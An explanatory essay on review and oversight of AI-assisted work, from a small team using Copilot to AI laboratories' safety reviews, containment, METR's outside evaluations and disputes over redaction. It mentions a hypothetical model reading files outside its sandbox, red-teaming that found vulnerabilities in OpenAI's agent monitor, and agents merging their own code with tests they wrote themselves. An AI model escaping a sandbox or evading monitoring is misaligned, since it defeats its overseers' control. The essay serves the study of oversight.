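Suppose Ines, Karl and Ruth run a booking website for dental clinics. They all direct Copilot, which opens 12 pull requests a day in total, and each of them can spend an hour a day on review. That is enough for 20 minutes on each of the six riskiest changes and 10 minutes on each of the others. If Copilot starts opening more than 12 a day, they give it less work.

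For the shorter reviews, they can adapt a ten-minute routine from GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. The reviewer first looks for weakened tests, then for new code that duplicates something the team already has. The reviewer spends most of the remaining time following one important path through the code, from the user's input to what the program does with it. Finally, the reviewer asks for a test that fails on the old code, because many of the performance tests that Qi and colleagues examined did not.

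Karl reviews Ines's changes, Ruth reviews Karl's and Ines reviews Ruth's. No two people approve each other's work, so a lenient reviewer can't expect a direct favour in return. Only the person who assigned a task gives Copilot instructions about it. The arrangement also has to cover the days when it breaks down:

| Situation | Who directs Copilot | Who approves | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
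| Ordinary day | Ines | Karl | The change merges |
| Karl has given Copilot instructions on Ines's change | Ines and Karl | Ruth | The change merges |
| Ruth is on holiday | Karl | Ines | Ruth reads the riskiest changes when she returns |
| The site fails at night | Ines, who is on call | Nobody | Karl reviews the repair by ten the next morning |

On GitHub, the three-person team protects the main branch, requires one approval, cancels approvals when the code changes, applies the rules to administrators and leaves Copilot's own approvals turned off. GitHub then doesn't count an approval from the person who assigned the task, but it accepts one from either of the other two, even if that person has steered the agent. To catch this, the team has to check the co-author names or write a small program to do it.

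The business owner, who writes no code, keeps the administrator account and settles disputes about what the website should do. For the night repair, Ines uses an emergency account that can merge without approval, and every use notifies the owner and the other two. The account can't delete patient records.

All three developers helped decide how patients prove who they are when they change a booking, so none of them can judge that decision as an outsider. Every three months, a developer from another small company spends half a day trying to change a test patient's booking without permission. In return, Karl spends half a day trying to break into that company's product.

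## How AI laboratories divide the roles

The three developers of the dental booking site bring in an outsider every three months because all three shaped the same decision. AI laboratories have this problem on a much larger scale. Their staff build the agents, use them to write code and do research, and then judge whether the next model is safe enough to use. Outsiders can check that judgement only if the laboratory lets them see research it normally keeps secret.

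### Code review at Anthropic

Claude Code writes 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude helped measure how much of the work it had led. Human ratings of a sample of the same work would help outsiders judge how far to trust the estimate.

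Anthropic runs Code Review, its AI reviewer, on nearly every pull request. A post by Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in October 2026, gives more detail on how the Claude Code team reviews code. Claude checks a change while the engineer is still working on it, and has usually reviewed and fixed it at least once before a colleague looks at it. This catches most routine mistakes and leaves people more time for larger questions.

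Osmani, Lunt and Wang would ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, should catch it. They consider "did a human read the code?" a poor measure of safety. Their approach is close to Ghanem's way of sorting changes by risk, and it is better than asking whether somebody clicked "approve". But somebody has to make this judgment for each change, and if the engineer who directed Claude decides that an automated check is enough, she has set the risk class of her own work.

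Continuous review also makes Claude a participant in the changes it reviews. The team could start a new session of Claude for the final check. That session would not have seen the earlier discussion, but it would still be the same model.

Willison himself thinks engineers must be able to verify what their agents did, but don't always have to read every line. He also tells engineers not to open pull requests with code they haven't reviewed. On this view, the participant should check the code before her colleagues review it. Otherwise the independent reviewer spends his 20 minutes finding unused functions and has no time left to think about stolen laptops.

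The programmer Armin Ronacher describes another use of human review in a passage that Willison quotes. Before agents, a developer who wanted to change a colleague's storage system usually had to read the colleague's code and ask questions about it. Much of the time this took was wasted, but some of it helped the two find out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. If Claude answers all the questions, the developers may never have that conversation. The company could then find it harder to choose an independent reviewer, because fewer people would understand code they had not worked on.

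### Agents that review agents at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that went further. Three engineers started a software product in late August 2025 with the rule that no person would write any of its code. Five months later, OpenAI's agent Codex had written about a million lines, the engineers had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the team had grown to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it.

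An engineer describes a task and starts Codex. Codex makes the change, reviews it, and asks other agents to review it too. It responds to their comments and revises the change until every agent reviewer approves it. People may review the pull request but don't have to, and Codex often merges its own work. For some features, it can now do everything from reproducing a bug to merging the fix, asking a person only when the work needs human judgement.

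Lopopolo writes that humans "always remain in the loop" because they set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check outcomes. By Baum and Laux's definition, the engineers are in the loop at the start, since nothing happens until someone writes a prompt. When Codex merges code, they are on the loop at most. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep and unable to interrupt them.

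The team made this choice because people had little time and attention to spare. Each engineer was responsible for an average of 3.5 pull requests a day. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each would take 70 minutes a day, but the average pull request was about 670 lines (a million lines across 1,500 pull requests), and few people could check that many properly in 20 minutes. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work. He says that merging with so few barriers would be irresponsible in a team with less output.

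How easily a mistake can be corrected depends more on the product than on the volume of code. Codex can repair a faulty internal tool the next morning, but if a faulty password reset lets someone steal an account, repairing the code won't return the account to its owner.

Codex also wrote the product's tests, the configuration of its automatic checks and the scripts that manage the repository, so passing those checks gave little independent assurance. The engineers kept some control over the standards by choosing rules for the structure of the code and having Codex write programs that automatically fail any change that breaks a rule.

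The team's agent reviewers seem to have blind spots. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and the engineers were the first to notice the problem. They used to spend every Friday cleaning up the untidy code. Once they had written down the principles they wanted, they could set agents to look for violations. Most of the resulting clean-up changes take less than a minute to review and are merged automatically.

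The experiment shows that a team can build a working product this way. Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults got past the agents or compare the agents with human reviewers, so it's unclear whether agents reviewing agents catch as many serious flaws as an independent person would. Lopopolo also warns that the results depend on how the team built this repository, and that nobody knows how such code will hold up over several years.

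### Who lets a model out at OpenAI

Releasing a new model deserves a stricter procedure than merging a pull request, because OpenAI can withdraw a model but can't undo what people have already done with it. Staff also use new models before the public does, so a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company before it's announced.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages of a model's development and use. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. When staff begin to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by customers. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

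Some safeguards take effect without a prior review. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on these rules, says that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A few days before publishing the rules, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which appears on its *Safety* news page.

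The automatic stop removes one conflict of interest. A researcher who has spent three months preparing a training run has a strong reason to believe an alarm is false, but the software stops the run without her approval. The conflict returns when someone has to decide whether to restart the run. A 35-second stop is also useful only if the person in charge is willing to order it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documents would form a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal for now, because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that is hard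 to predict.

Suppose a model in training finds a way to read files outside its sandbox. The researchers close the gap, search the logs for similar attempts, and write a safety case for continuing. They are the obvious choice to write it because they know how the model got out. But they also want their run to finish, which creates an advocacy threat. The reviewer should therefore list the ways a model could get out before reading their case, as with an agent's summary.

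OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, assigns the jobs of recommending, deciding and overseeing to different groups:

- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs before deployment.
- OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects those recommendations.
- The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors oversees the decisions.

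Under its framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" danger level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

This arrangement separates advice from the final decision, but the advisers may still be involved in the work they review. A leader in the advisory group might run a department that helped build the model. The people who can reject the group's advice are also responsible for the company's research and sales. The board committee is further from the daily work, so it resembles the password company's internal auditor, while the advisory group is more like the security reviewer. It is unclear who prepares the evidence for the stage reviews introduced in November, or whether the 2025 groups make the decisions in those reviews.

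OpenAI also has a document written for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It applies to models released outside the company and, in some cases, to models that only staff use, if the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A model that helps staff with research for months before its release might therefore be only partly covered during those months, when outsiders know least about it.

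### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess the dangers of its own models. One section covers automated research and development. If AI speeds up AI research enough, the company could develop dangerous models faster than it learns to make them safe. Anthropic has its own risk assessment team, and co-founder Sam McCandlish is the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy. A co-founder has an obvious interest in the company's success, and this self-interest threat is a good reason to have an outsider check the reports.

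The outside reviewer has been METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, the wording and level of detail of its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to them. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

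METR had more information than the public when it made this judgement. The February report relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR had seen some of it. But according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the public report.

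*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private version the company gave METR. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

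The public sentence was accurate if the central estimate of 1.97 was right, since that is less than 2. A reviewer who checked the sentence only against that estimate would have passed it. METR had both the estimate and the doubts about it, so it could see that the sentence understated how close the company was to the threshold. Agents' summaries can mislead in the same way.

The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to faster research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR, the outside reviewer, disagreed about how near the next danger might be, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

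### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November 2026 together with a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

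Anthropic's researchers gave a very different estimate in informal polls on the company's chat system, where they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work on average. Brinsa points out that their own speed is a separate question, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful. METR gave the polls little weight. The polls illustrate why a company shouldn't rely on participants to measure the whole process. Each researcher can see how fast her own part has become, but not how much it contributes to a better model.

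Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions affected them. It listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down.

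The remaining evidence doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests, has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable calculations put the figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean research has hardly accelerated. METR settled on a figure near two partly because of evidence that readers can't see, so they have to trust its judgement more than METR thought ideal.

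Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that this would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify, but he considered the missing details commercially sensitive. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decided what to withhold. A second outside group could read the unredacted study and publish a judgement on whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusion, without revealing any of that evidence. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a more forceful solution, a congressional subpoena requiring Anthropic to provide the information.

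By the standards of IEEE 1012, METR had technical independence, since it chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but its managerial independence was weaker. Anthropic could decline requests for data. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about this. METR never asked to try the unreleased models, so it worked entirely from records and interviews.

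METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such conflicts are likely to come up again because few people understand frontier AI research well enough to assess it, and the laboratories want to hire the same people.

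METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but in this case it criticised Anthropic anyway. METR depends on laboratories much as Gujarat's pollution auditors depended on the plants that chose them, although it risks losing access instead of fees. A system that works only when the reviewer is willing to risk its access is fragile. It would be less fragile if a regulator or industry body assigned the evaluators.

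Anthropic's public position changed soon after METR's reports. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy seemed to have been crossed already. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have contributed to that decision, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

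### Outside evaluators with a desk in the office

Anthropic had begun to give outsiders more regular access before METR's study ended. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided six METR employees with company equipment and workspace in October. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), their access nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive details.

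An evaluator who works in the laboratory's office can ask about a chart over lunch and learn that it leaves out the last two months, but after a year there may find it harder to write that a friend's safety argument is weak. METR could reduce this familiarity threat by rotating its staff and having colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic review their drafts. It should also be careful about giving advice, because if it told Anthropic how to redesign its staff survey, it would be judging its own design when the next risk report came out.

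Evaluators need to be able to test what they are given access to. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. For example, METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This exercise resembles planting faults for a reviewer to find, and it produces stronger evidence than reading a description of the monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working system, but METR hasn't verified this.

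OpenAI announced a wider programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to assess OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. The programme's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. A cooling-off period usually makes someone wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, which would address the kind of job offer that METR had to disclose at Anthropic.

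Using several evaluators also makes it harder for a company to punish one of them for criticism. If OpenAI ended METR's access after an unfavourable report, the other three could say so publicly. The benefit would be smaller if all four used similar tests, or if each saw only its own part of the company.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside AI companies might act against their developers. Anthropic, Google (which owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and OpenAI took part. They let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, as backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains, and METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose.

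The pilot had far fewer problems with redaction than the later study of Anthropic. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. One likely reason is that evidence about how agents misbehave is less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to train models faster. The pilot studied the agents, so Google's participation doesn't show who at Google DeepMind reviews a model or who decides on its release.

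### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Safety staff can see things that an outside evaluator may never think to ask for, but the company they review can fire them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

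The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public facts don't show which account is right. An outsider would need to know what information was shared, what the policies on sharing it were at the time, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules. METR is poorly placed to judge the case because it was party to some of the disputed communication.

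A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, including those that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Its safety researchers also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for giving an evaluator necessary information. If the rules are vague, the company can sincerely regard as a leak what the researcher considered part of the job. Other employees will see how the dispute ends and may tell the next evaluator less. Some of Boeing's delegated reviewers were similarly afraid to report pressure.

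A laboratory can settle much of this before a dispute arises. It can write down what its safety staff may share with each evaluator, and name someone who can decide unclear cases within a day. It could also bar the dismissal of anyone whose job is to review the company's safety unless a board committee hears both sides and approves. The company could still dismiss a researcher who leaked secrets, but the researcher would first get a hearing from people further from the dispute. OpenAI's November protocols for outside assessors include sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes.

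### Who took part, who can see and who can stop

At these laboratories, the people furthest from the work generally have the least power to stop it. Codex's agent reviewers can hold up a change, and OpenAI's leadership can refuse to release a model. METR can publish a conclusion, but research at Anthropic would continue whatever METR concluded, so its role there was neither a gate nor a switch in Baum and Laux's terms. METR's influence depends on whether executives, directors or governments act on what it publishes.

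| Arrangement | Part in the work | Answers to | Access | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude as reviewer of code at Anthropic | Often wrote the code and fixed it during review | Anthropic staff, who set its instructions | The code | Comments; a person can act on them or ignore them |
| Agents as reviewers in OpenAI's Codex project | Codex reviews its own changes and asks other agents to review them | The engineering team | The code, the running product and its logs | Codex revises until they are satisfied; no person has to approve |
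| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, under the 2025 framework | Company leaders; their part in each model is unclear | OpenAI's leadership | Unclear | Recommends; leadership decides and a board committee oversees |
| OpenAI's stage reviews, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A model can't move to the next stage without passing |
| Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Employees; their part in each model is unclear | Anthropic's management | Wide internal access | Unclear |
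| METR's study of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | None | METR | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models; most of the key evidence is not public | None |
| METR's pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | None | METR | Internal models and their reasoning; the companies' private reports are not public | None |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Outside organisations | Their own organisations | On site; the extent is unclear | Unclear |
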